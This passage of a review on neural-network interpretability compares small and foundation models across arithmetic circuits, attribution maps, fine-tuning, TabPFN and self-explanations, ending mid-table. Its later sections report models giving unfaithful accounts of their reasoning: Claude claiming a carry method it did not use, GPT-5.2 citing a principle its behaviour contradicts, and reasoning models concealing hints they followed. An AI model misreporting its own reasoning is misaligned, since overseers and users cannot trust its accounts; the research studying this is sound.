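A Pizza network also starts with numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. Modulo 5, the pairs 3 + 4, 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 all give 2, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line is closest to the midpoint. This divides the circle into slices. The method fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines cross. The network compensates by using several circles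 with the numbers in different orders. One network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

Small design choices affect which algorithm a network learns. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the Clock algorithm, and wider ones the Pizza algorithm. In one Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in each circle's outputs. The Clock formula explained about 75%, even though it describes the wrong algorithm, so an explanation can fit fairly well and still be wrong about the mechanism.

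Many networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Among networks that got every test sum right, only 34% of those with one layer placed the numbers in clean circles, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. These shares are low partly because the definition of a circle was strict and the experiment used an unusual range of attention strengths. Even so, a network can get every test answer right on a narrow task without using a mechanism that people already understand.

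### The same network with and without pretraining

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) used ordinary addition for something close to a fair test of pretraining in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, on sums of two numbers up to 260, and trained the same architecture on the same task from random weights.

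The pretrained network got 99.74% of new sums right. Its layers first arrive at an approximate answer and then refine it, using waves across the possible answers. For 15 + 93, slow waves favour numbers near 108. Fast waves, which repeat every 2, 2.5, 5 or 10 numbers, distinguish even from odd numbers and pick out the last digit. To test this, the researchers removed slow or fast waves from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLP layers or both, and measured accuracy:

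| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The mistakes also fitted the explanation. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, the network often got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in attention, its mistakes were smaller than 6.

The network trained from scratch reached only 94.44% and had no fast waves. It was often off by one, apparently because it could only estimate the size of the answer. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch got 54% of sums right, but it reached 100% in all five runs when the researchers gave it a pretrained model's number vectors and kept them fixed. So pretraining helped mainly by providing a good representation of numbers, which the rest of the network could learn to use starting from random weights.

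This supports the idea that broad training produces better organised representations, since general text had taught the model that numbers have last digits and can be odd or even. But narrow training can produce waves too, as Nanda's network shows, although its task may have encouraged them because numbers wrap around in modular addition. The researchers also didn't work out in detail how the less accurate network estimates its answers. That method could be as simple to explain as the waves, so the experiment doesn't establish which of the two networks is easier to understand.

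*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained transformers of up to about 100 million parameters from scratch on addition, and fine-tuned a pretrained Pythia model with a billion parameters on the same task. Both kinds of network learned the digits in the opposite order to the one people use to work them out. Broad pretraining therefore didn't make the model learn addition in a more human order, but networks that learn digits in the same order can still end up with different mechanisms.

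### A helix inside GPT-J

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines how GPT-J, Pythia and Llama models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers from 0 to 99 without any extra training on arithmetic. GPT-J got 80.5% of these sums right, and the Llama model got 98%.

The models represent a number as both a distance along a line and a position on each of several circles, which together form a kind of helix. Nine quantities describe each number a: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. For example, 36 has the same position as 6 on the T = 10 circle, and the same position as every other even number on the T = 2 circle.

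To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum, replaced its representation of the first number with a helix for a different number, and measured how far the output moved towards the new answer. At best, the helix had 86% of the effect of inserting the model's real representation, compared with 37% for a description using powers of the number. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

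They propose that the models use a version of the Clock. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for both numbers to the last token, middle MLP layers build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. With all but 1% of the neurons held at their average values, the model still solved 80% of the test sums. When formulas based on the helix replaced the activity of the remaining 1%, the model kept about 75% of that performance. Multiplying the two figures suggests that the formulas alone account for roughly 60% of the right answers.

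Kantamneni and Tegmark don't know exactly how the middle layers combine two helices into one. They suspect that the layers use the trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate that step, and they note that Nanda's team couldn't isolate it in the small network either. They cite later work that did explain how the MLP layer computes the angle in the Pizza algorithm, so researchers have got further on this step with a small network.

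### Or a bag of heuristics?

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) also covers GPT-J and Pythia but describes their arithmetic differently. Based mainly on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it argues that the models combine many simple rules instead of following one algorithm. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and another might respond because the first number is even. Each rule slightly raises the scores of certain answers, and the right answer, 158, ends up with the highest total.

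The researchers first located a circuit for arithmetic by exchanging activations between pairs of problems. They measured its faithfulness as

F = (score of the circuit − score with nothing) / (score of the full model − score with nothing)

where the score shows how strongly the model favours the right answer, and "with nothing" means that every component is held at its average. The circuit scored 0.96 on average across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. But this figure only shows that the researchers found the right components. Most of the model's MLP layers belong to the circuit, so it says little about what they compute.

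To explain the computation, the team examined the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers. A program matched 91% of them to rules that people can state. Accuracy started at about 95%. Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The drop was only partial, presumably because other rules still supported the right answer.

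The rules were less useful for explaining mistakes. Problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, but the neurons contributed slightly less to the right answer. Someone who knew all the rules would still find it hard to predict which problems the model gets wrong.

The two explanations may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds when the answer is even follows a wave with a period of 2, and one that responds to a last digit of 5 could follow a wave with a period of 10. Nikankin and colleagues consider such waves only one part of a more complex mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one of several methods working together. Whether an overall algorithm connects the neurons remains unsettled.

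### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to trace how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the answer. In it, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another path determines the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95. This resembles the way GPT-2 XL combines slow and fast waves.

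When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the 1. The graph for that answer showed the same two paths as before. The model had learned to give a plausible explanation of addition separately from learning to add.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of publication, the model in effect added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does part of the addition, and it also shows that the model uses one mechanism for quite different tasks.

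The researchers don't say what overall share of Claude's additions these paths explain, and they present the examples as cases where their method worked. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, explains that the features come from a substitute network that only approximates Claude.

### Completeness, certainty and effort

The percentages for these explanations measure different things, so ranking the explanations by them would be misleading. The 95% for Nanda's network is a share of the variation in its outputs, the 96% for Llama concerns the location of the circuit, and the roughly 60% for GPT-J concerns right answers. It is more useful to compare what happens when researchers keep only what they can explain. The small network's loss fell, while GPT-J no longer produced a large share of its right answers.

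Researchers can also be more certain about the small networks. They can test a network that adds modulo 113 on all 12,769 possible sums, and they can prove a minimum accuracy for a network that finds the largest of four numbers. The evidence for language models comes from samples of short problems, and several of the tests used only problems that the model had already solved. Two teams that ran careful experiments on GPT-J still disagree about whether it uses a single algorithm. Small networks can use different algorithms too, but the Clock and the Pizza imply different patterns in the outputs, so researchers can usually tell which one a circular network is using.

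Effort is harder to compare, since none of the teams reports the hours it spent. Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took a lot of manual work, even though the network performed only one task. Kantamneni and Tegmark could then start from the Clock when they studied much larger models, so part of the work on small networks also helped explain large ones. An addition feature found in a language model may also help researchers explain other behaviour, such as how the model dates a citation, whereas the small network has no behaviour beyond modular addition to explain.

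A direct test could use the two versions of GPT-2 XL, which share an architecture and a task. Researchers would first train the version without pretraining for longer, or on more examples, until it was as accurate as the pretrained one. They would then replace the important neurons in each with the simplest formulas that fit and compare how much accuracy remains.

### Is the small network clear because its task is narrow?

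Ordinary addition with separate digits is slightly harder than modular addition, because a carry can pass through many columns. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, explained a one-layer network trained for this task. They found that it was about 99% accurate but failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry passes through several digits.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, then trained two-layer networks that were 99.9999% accurate. The networks sorted each pair of digits into three cases: a sum of 10 or more always produces a carry, a sum of 9 produces one only if a carry comes in from the pair to its right, and a sum of 8 or less never does. All seven networks used this algorithm, although they differed in their random starting weights and in the number of digits they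 handled. The researchers couldn't test all ten billion possible sums of two five-digit numbers, but they knew the rules of addition well enough to list the difficult cases and check those.

They also broadened the task by copying the weights of an addition network into a larger one and training it on both addition and subtraction. In one such network, 42 of the 48 copied components that it used still helped with addition, and 40 helped with subtractions that have a positive answer. Most of the copied components had become polysemantic, so adding just one closely related task made individual components harder to label. The researchers could reuse much of their explanation, but they report only progress towards fully understanding the combined network.

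Broader tasks don't always have this effect on the mechanism. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained small transformers on modular addition with numbers given either directly or through variables, as in "x is 3". The networks used the same addition module in both cases. A researcher who understood that module would only need to explain how the network looks up the variables.

The board game Othello is a better test of whether narrow training makes a network understandable, because it is a narrow task without a short formula. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, known as Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, so the network has to track the position of every disc, although its input never includes the board. The researchers could read the disc positions from the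 network's activations, and changing these activations changed the moves it predicted. They had found an understandable representation of the board, but had not yet explained how the network computes it.

Work cited by Kumar and colleagues found that the Othello network uses many narrow rules. Nikankin and colleagues argue that such rules could be enough to predict every legal move in Othello, whereas no simple rule of this kind is likely to work for all of arithmetic. Even so, the Othello network, trained only on that game, is organised much like the arithmetic mechanism they found in a general language model. The task-specific CoinRun player was similar in that it had other ways to avoid saws besides its saw feature.

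Narrow training therefore doesn't seem to be enough to produce a clean mechanism. The best-explained networks learned tasks for which people already knew a short solution, or could recognise one when they found it. The lesion classifier lacks this advantage because nobody can list every possible photograph of a mole, and dermatologists don't have a formula for melanoma that researchers could look for in the network's weights.

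## Are the individual predictions of an adapted foundation model easier or harder to explain?

A patient needs to know the reason for one diagnosis, not how the whole network works. If the clinic uses a general encoder with a linear probe, an attribution map has to trace that diagnosis back through both. The probe is much smaller than the encoder, but how the clinic trains it can change the map a great deal.

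### Maps from a frozen encoder

*How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle et al., 2025) compared maps for five ResNet-50 encoders. One was trained with human labels, three (MoCo v2, BYOL and DINO) were trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, and the fifth was CLIP. The researchers froze each encoder and trained linear probes on it to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 categories, using two standard loss functions. With softmax cross-entropy, the probe divides a total probability of 100% among the categories, while with binary cross-entropy it makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each one.

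To score the maps, the researchers joined photographs of different categories into a grid. They calculated what share of the positive attribution for one category fell on the photograph of that category. In a grid of four, a map spread evenly would score 25%.

The table gives scores for two kinds of map. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a category's score and works backwards through an ordinary network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it. A B-cos network is modified so that each category's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that depend on the image. The terms of that sum make up the map.

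| Encoder | LRP, softmax loss | LRP, binary loss | B-cos, softmax loss | B-cos, binary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 9% | 32% | 15% | 87% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% | 48% | 81% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% | 43% | 71% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% | 43% | 80% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% | – | – |

The binary loss produced better-placed maps in every case. Accuracy hardly changed, differing by less than one percentage point for the four ordinary encoders other than CLIP.

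### Same predictions, different maps

Gairola and colleagues suspect that the softmax loss produces worse maps because it depends only on the differences between scores. If y_k is the score for category k and c is the correct category, the loss is

−log [exp(y_c) / Σₖ exp(yₖ)]

Adding the same weights to every category in a probe changes every score for a given input by the same amount. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the loss stays the same.

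Suppose a photograph of a melanoma has pigment at strength 2 and a ruler at strength 3, and the clinic wants to distinguish only melanomas from harmless moles. Here are two probes it might end up with:

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma score | pigment = 2 | pigment + ruler = 5 |
| Harmless mole score | −pigment = −2 | −pigment + ruler = 1 |
| Softmax probability of melanoma | 98% | 98% |
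| Softmax loss | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Binary loss | 0.25 | 1.32 |

A map of the melanoma score shows only pigment for Probe A, but for Probe B it attributes three of the five points to the ruler. Softmax training does not favour either probe. Binary training favours Probe A because Probe B gives the wrong diagnosis a score of 1, or a probability of 73%. When Gairola and colleagues built such a pair of equivalent probes for a real encoder, the map scores were 65.7% and 11.9%.

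Probe B's map is accurate in a narrow sense, since the ruler adds 3 to the melanoma score. But the ruler also adds 3 to the harmless-mole score, so it doesn't affect the diagnosis. A doctor could avoid this problem by asking what explains the difference between the two scores, which is 4 for both probes and comes entirely from pigment.

All of this also applies to task-specific networks. A lesion classifier trained from scratch with a softmax loss has the same freedom in its last layer, and the clinic could retrain that layer too.

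### Does the last layer matter more than the pretraining?

Gairola and colleagues conclude that how the classification layer is trained affects explanation scores more than the choice of encoder does, although the layer holds less than 10% of the parameters. Their B-cos results support this, because changing the loss raised the scores by 28 to 72 points, while the encoders differed by only 16 points when they all used the binary loss. Their LRP results don't support it, because changing the loss added 18 to 40 points, but the encoders differed by up to 60 points with the same loss.

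The ranking of the encoders also depends on the type of map. With the binary loss, the encoder trained on labels had the worst LRP maps but the best B-cos maps, so the experiment can't settle whether training on labels makes predictions easier to explain. It provides even less evidence about the effect of broader training data, because only CLIP learned from a broader collection than ImageNet. CLIP's LRP maps were better than those of the encoder trained on labels, but worse than those of the three encoders trained on ImageNet without labels.

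The grid test also can't show whether a map highlights the lesion itself, which matters in the clinic. A map gets a perfect score for highlighting anything in the correct photograph, including the ruler beside the lesion. Deleting pixels tests faithfulness more directly, because removing the pixels that a faithful map marks as unimportant should leave the prediction mostly unchanged. For ordinary networks, the binary loss consistently improved results on this test only for LRP maps, while results for other methods were mixed.

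The clinic could also replace the linear probe with a small network of several layers. With three B-cos layers on top of DINO, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.1%, and the score for another kind of map rose from 70% to 89%. Ordinary layers also improved accuracy, but they often made the maps worse on ImageNet. With either kind of layer, a doctor could no longer check the calculations by hand, as they could with a linear probe's sum.

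### What fine-tuning does to an existing mechanism

Fine-tuning changes the encoder itself, so an explanation worked out beforehand may no longer hold. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested this on the language model Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. The models read which object was in each of seven boxes, then had to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the".

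In the original model, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads that does this by position. Some heads work out where in the list the right box appears, others pass that position along, and a last group fetches the object found there. The researchers then switched off all the other heads in each model:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
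|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with small add-on weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with all weights adjusted | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. The heads also kept their roles after fine-tuning. When the researchers copied the outputs of the fetching heads from an arithmetic model into the original model, the original model's accuracy rose to the arithmetic model's level. An explanation of the original model therefore covered most of what the fine-tuned models did on this task. The rest came from additional heads in the arithmetic models' own circuits, which had 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72.

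When fine-tuning extends an old mechanism, it can also mislead someone explaining a single prediction. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small transformers to count letters in artificial strings, mostly *a*. They then fine-tuned the models to count *b*, using strings that usually had exactly one more *b* than *a*. A model could get those strings right by counting *a* and adding one.

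Some models seem to have learned this. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored their ability to count a's, and a linear probe could still recover the number of a's from the activations. Jain and colleagues call the small added part a wrapper. Someone who saw such a model answer "5" for a string with five b's would naturally assume that it had counted the b's. Models that had been trained to count b's more often during pretraining tended to avoid the shortcut.

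The researchers found similar persistence in models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then to write them again. Under one procedure, the share of stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% after 30 training steps. In a model that had never learned about twists, it rose from 12% to 31%. The first model had evidently kept much of the ability while rarely showing it.

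### When the model couldn't do the task before

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that results like those of Prakash and colleagues come from tasks that the original model already does fairly well. They chose five kinds of math problem that their models initially did badly, such as continuing a number sequence or finding a least common multiple. Fine-tuning mostly kept the same components in the circuits but changed the connections between them. On three of the tasks, connections changed at two to three times the rate of components from one stage of training to the next.

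Some of that gap is expected, because adding or removing one component can change many connections. Still, the gap suggests that a list of important components made before fine-tuning may remain useful afterward, even when the earlier explanation of how they work together does not.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, found direct evidence of this in Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls the answer towards it. In each model, they identified the 5% of connections that contributed most to the effect. The original models shared about 65% of these connections with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained further to follow requests.

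This overlap poorly predicted whether a circuit would work in the other version. For low numbers, the original Qwen model's own top connections recovered 92% of the effect, while the same number of connections chosen by their rank in the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%. Circuits for high numbers often transferred much better. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high numbers overlapped only slightly more, at 66% to 71%, but each worked well in place of the other.

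The clinic's encoder has never diagnosed a lesion, so fine-tuning it may be closer to the cases that Wang and colleagues studied than to the box problem. However, all these experiments used language models, and none involved explaining a medical image.

Researchers may be able to avoid starting again by explaining only the difference between the two versions. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models, so researchers can look for features that only one of them has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) argues that as models become more complex, knowing what changed is more valuable than analysing each new model exhaustively. But standard crosscoders favour shared features, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing versions miss subtle changes from narrow fine-tuning, which is the kind the clinic would do. A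 classifier trained from scratch doesn't offer this option, because it has no earlier, already explained version to compare it with.

### More accurate, but less like human categories

Fine-tuning may also change what the terms of an explanation mean. *SENTECON* (Lin and Morency, 2023) aims to explain a language model's predictions with categories that people already use. It takes 52 categories from a dictionary that psychologists built to sort words into groups such as family and anger. For each category, it averages a language model's representations of the words in that category. A new sentence then gets 52 scores, each measuring how similar its representation is to one of these averages. A linear layer turns the scores into a prediction, so people can see how much each category contributed.

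When the language model was fine-tuned first, accuracy rose from 86.5% to 93.4% at judging whether sentences from film reviews were positive, and from 47.7% to 57.2% at naming the emotion in lines from the TV series *Friends*.

Lin and Morency also had six people rate how strongly each category was present in 100 lines from *Friends*. Before fine-tuning, the model's scores matched these ratings much better than counts of the dictionary's words did. After fine-tuning on the series, the scores matched the ratings much less well than the word counts did. A reader could still follow the sum exactly, but the "family" score would no longer measure what the reader takes "family" to mean.

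Lin and Morency don't know why this happened. Perhaps fine-tuning moved lines with the same emotion closer together regardless of topic, so that the family score partly measured emotion. They tested agreement with only one dataset and one dictionary, so the loss may not be typical. But Huh and colleagues found a similar drop in CLIP models, which became less aligned with language models after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

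### When the training data are part of the input

Foundation models for tables change how much computation it takes to explain a prediction. TabPFN, one such model, was pretrained on about 10 million artificial datasets. A hospital can give it a table of past patients with known diagnoses and get a prediction for a new patient without changing any of the model's weights. The past patients work like the examples in a language model's prompt.

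An ordinary model takes effort to train but then predicts cheaply. TabPFN needs no training on the hospital's data, but it has to process the whole table every time it predicts. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, count the connections between rows in one pass of the original version. With n training rows and m new rows, the number is

n(n − 1)/2 + nm

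Many explanation methods need a large number of predictions. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one column of the test data and measures how much worse the predictions become. Repeating this r times for each of p features takes 1 + rp rounds of prediction. In Mindful Modeler's *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models*, Christoph Molnar did this with 700 training rows, 300 test rows, five features and five repeats. The 26 rounds (1 + 5 × 5) took 104 seconds on a laptop, far longer than a random forest (a collection of decision trees) would need.

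A different method leaves a feature out, trains the model again and compares the results. This is usually slower than shuffling the feature. When Molnar timed both methods for a single feature in a random forest, leaving it out took ten times as long as shuffling it. With TabICL, another foundation model for tables, the two methods took about the same time, because "training again" just means deleting a column from the input.

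Here is what the formula of Rundel and colleagues gives for a table of this size:

| Calculation | Passes through the model | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 1 | 0.45 million |
| Permutation importance, one shuffle at a time | 26 | 11.8 million |
| Permutation importance, all shuffles in one pass | 1 | 5.7 million |
| Leaving out each feature in turn | 6 | 2.7 million |

Putting all the shuffled rows into one pass cuts computation by about half, because the model processes the training rows only once, but it takes more memory.

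The method that needs less computation measures something slightly different. Suppose the table contains two nearly identical measurements of blood pressure. Shuffling one of them can make the predictions much worse if the model relies on it, but leaving it out may make almost no difference, because the model can use the other. Molnar describes this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data.

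### Explaining one patient's result

Both of those methods describe a model's behaviour over a whole test set. A common way to explain the prediction for one patient is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It is a weighted average of the changes in the prediction from adding a feature to each possible combination of the other features. Six features have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, and 20 have more than a million.

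Retraining an ordinary model for each combination of features is rarely practical. The standard shortcut is to keep the original model and fill in the left-out features with values from other patients, as if the features were independent. This can create impossible patients, such as a pregnant man. With TabPFN, the hospital can delete those columns from the table and run the model again.

Rundel and colleagues compared the two approaches on three datasets with six features each. For the same amount of computation, deleting the columns almost always came closer to the exact Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) similarly gives a newer TabPFN only the features in each combination. It also notes that adding rows to the input slows the predictions.

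A hospital can delete rows as easily as columns, so it can check whether a past patient's record affected a new patient's result by removing that row and running one extra pass. Finding out how much one photograph influenced the lesion classifier would require retraining the classifier. A thorough analysis of the rows still takes much more computation than a single check. Rundel and colleagues needed nearly 10,000 passes to estimate the value of each row in a table of 3,072.

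So a single TabPFN prediction is harder to explain with some methods and easier with others. All of these methods describe how the prediction depends on the table, but they don't explain what the model learned from its millions of artificial datasets.

### Explanations in words

A generative model can also produce an explanation of its own prediction, which the clinic's image encoder, TabPFN and the lesion classifier can't do. This explanation may be false. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly, but its explanation that it had carried the 1 was wrong.

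Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much such accounts help an observer predict what the model will do next. In one of their seven tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. Another language model then predicts the first model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without it. If A is the share of correct predictions, the normalised gain is

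(A with explanation − A without explanation) / (1 − A without explanation)

For example, if the explanation raises correct predictions from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. An explanation that makes every prediction correct has a gain of 100%, and a misleading one has a negative gain.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about it that an outsider couldn't work out from the case alone.

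However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to steer into the men.

The test measures whether an explanation helps observers predict a model's answers, not whether it shows how the model reached them. Claude's explanation that it carries the 1 would probably score well, because someone who believed it would predict the right sums. The observers were language models, and people might learn more or less from the same explanations.

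### Do larger models explain themselves more faithfully?

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) examined 75 models from 13 families and found that larger and more capable models were consistently more faithful on every measure they used.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found the same trend with a different test. They asked ten Llama and Qwen models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, to classify a text and then edit it as little as possible so that their answer would change. An edit counts as faithful if the model gives a different answer to the new text. The share of faithful edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

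A model can pass this test by using its knowledge of the task, even if it has no knowledge of itself. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" in a film review will probably change the model's own answer, but it would also change almost any competent classifier's answer. Larger models may do better partly because they are better at editing.

The results of Mayne and colleagues are more mixed. Explanations became steadily more useful with size among the six Qwen models and tended to improve in the Gemma family, but the researchers found no clear trend among the commercial models. The share of highly misleading explanations followed a similar pattern:

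| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 15.1% (0.6 billion parameters) | 7.4% (32 billion) |
| Gemma 3 | 12.9% (1 billion) | 6.2% (27 billion) |
| GPT-5 | 8.4% (nano) | 7.7% (5.2) |
| Claude 4.5 | 8.8% (Haiku) | 6.4% (Opus) |
| Gemini 3 | 5.8% (Flash) | 7.8% (Pro) |

Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly, and that size matters little beyond a modest level of ability. That would also fit the steep rise Kalyvas and colleagues found, since their smallest model had 1 billion parameters. A gain of 12 points per doubling can't continue for long, because the share of successful edits can't exceed 100%.

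Training seems to matter as well as size. *Lie to Me* (2026) added hints to questions and checked whether 12 open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, acknowledged the hints in that reasoning. The most and least faithful models differed by 50 percentage points, and the results depended on the model family, the training approach and the type of hint. Models seemed less likely to acknowledge hints that worked through social pressure, such as deference to an authority. In a hospital, a model could go along with a senior doctor's suggested diagnosis and then explain its answer entirely in terms of the symptoms.

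The wording of the request can make an explanation look better but less faithful. When Kalyvas and colleagues had the models first name the key evidence and then edit it, the edits were smaller and overlapped more with the words people had marked as important. But the edits changed the models' own answers less often, which means the explanations were less faithful.

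## Is the difference built in, or can training remove it?

Four projects have trained foundation models differently to make them easier to explain. Some measures of interpretability improved a great deal, though performance usually fell. This suggests that at least part of the difficulty comes from how developers ordinarily train these models, and is not an inevitable result of broad training. The results are weaker evidence about the gap between foundation models and task-specific networks, because some of the same changes also make task-specific networks easier to explain.

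### Training CLIP to ignore tiny changes

Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, started with a finished CLIP model. For each training image, a program searches for a barely visible change to the pixels that moves CLIP's representation as far as possible. Training then adjusts the encoder so that the representation stays close to the original one. Leaving out some added noise, the encoder's weights minimise

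max over δ of ½‖f(x + δ) − I‖² − h(δ)

where x is the image, δ is the change, f is the encoder being fine-tuned, and I is the original CLIP's representation of x. The term h limits how far any pixel can move.

Adversarial training also cleans up attribution maps. The simplest kind of map shows the gradient, which is how much CLIP's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. If each pixel can move by at most ε, the most damaging change moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction worsens the score, and the damage is roughly ε times the sum of the gradients' absolute values. Training against such changes lowers that sum, much as the penalty in a sparse autoencoder lowers the sum of its feature strengths, and leaves a map with few bright pixels.

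Gong and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet photographs without captions, passing through the data twice. The number of units that a program matched to a recognisable concept rose from 42 to 159. As with Network Dissection, such a count depends on how close a match has to be. The researchers also checked how often the brightest point of a map fell on the object named in the prompt:

| Type of map | Original CLIP | After fine-tuning |
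|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 26% | 71% |
| Grad-CAM, which uses a late layer | 51% | 74% |
| Grad-ECLIP, designed for CLIP | 87% | 87% |

The best method already worked well on the original model, so much of CLIP's apparent opacity on this test came from the simpler methods, and fine-tuning mainly helped those. With a linear probe on the encoder, as the clinic would use, the simple gradient again improved a lot, but Grad-CAM stayed at about 33%.

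In a small user study, 20 people saw a photograph and four unlabelled Grad-CAM maps, and tried to pick the map for the correct category. When CLIP had classified the photograph correctly, they did about equally well with the original and fine-tuned versions (73% and 74%). When CLIP had misclassified it, they chose correctly 40% of the time with the original and 65% with the fine-tuned version. The study used only five photographs in each group, and people often just picked the map with the fewest highlighted pixels.

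The cost depends on how large a change CLIP has to withstand. The researchers measured it on a larger version of CLIP, using ImageNet and 13 other collections of images:

| Largest change to a pixel, out of 255 | ImageNet | Average of the other 13 | Satellite photographs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74.9% | 73.0% | 62.7% |
| 1 | 75.9% | 70.1% | 31.6% |
| 2 | 74.6% | 67.1% | 24.7% |
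| 4 | 70.9% | 61.0% | 18.6% |

At the weakest setting, satellite photographs account for more than four-fifths of the average loss. The model became less broad, probably because the fine-tuning data contained few images resembling satellite photographs. Gong and colleagues suggest that more diverse data would reduce the loss. Most of their interpretability results come from the strongest setting, which also causes the largest loss, but they report that the weakest setting already makes the maps much cleaner.

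The same fine-tuning produced cleaner maps for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels and for MONET, a foundation model trained on about 105,000 skin images with descriptions. In the MONET examples, the highlighted areas were more focused on the lesions. The method is therefore promising for clinical use, but it could help either model.

### Converting a finished network

B-cos networks, whose maps did well in the experiments by Gairola and colleagues, used to require training from scratch. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to convert already trained networks.

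An ordinary unit adds a constant, called a bias, to its weighted sum w · x. A B-cos unit in a converted network computes

|cos(x, w)|^(B − 1) × (w · x)

where cos(x, w) measures how closely the input's pattern matches the unit's weights. With B = 2, an input with a cosine of 0.9 keeps 90% of its weighted sum, and one with a cosine of 0.2 keeps only 20%. The unit can respond strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that really occur in images.

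With B = 1, the extra factor disappears, so an ordinary network is already a B-cos network with biases. Arya and colleagues set B to 2, removed the biases and fine-tuned the network to recover its accuracy. The biases matter because they add something to the score that no pixel contributed. For ResNet-18, the researchers tested the maps with grids of photographs from different categories, as Gairola and colleagues did:

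| Version of ResNet-18 | Accuracy on ImageNet | Share of the map on the right photograph |
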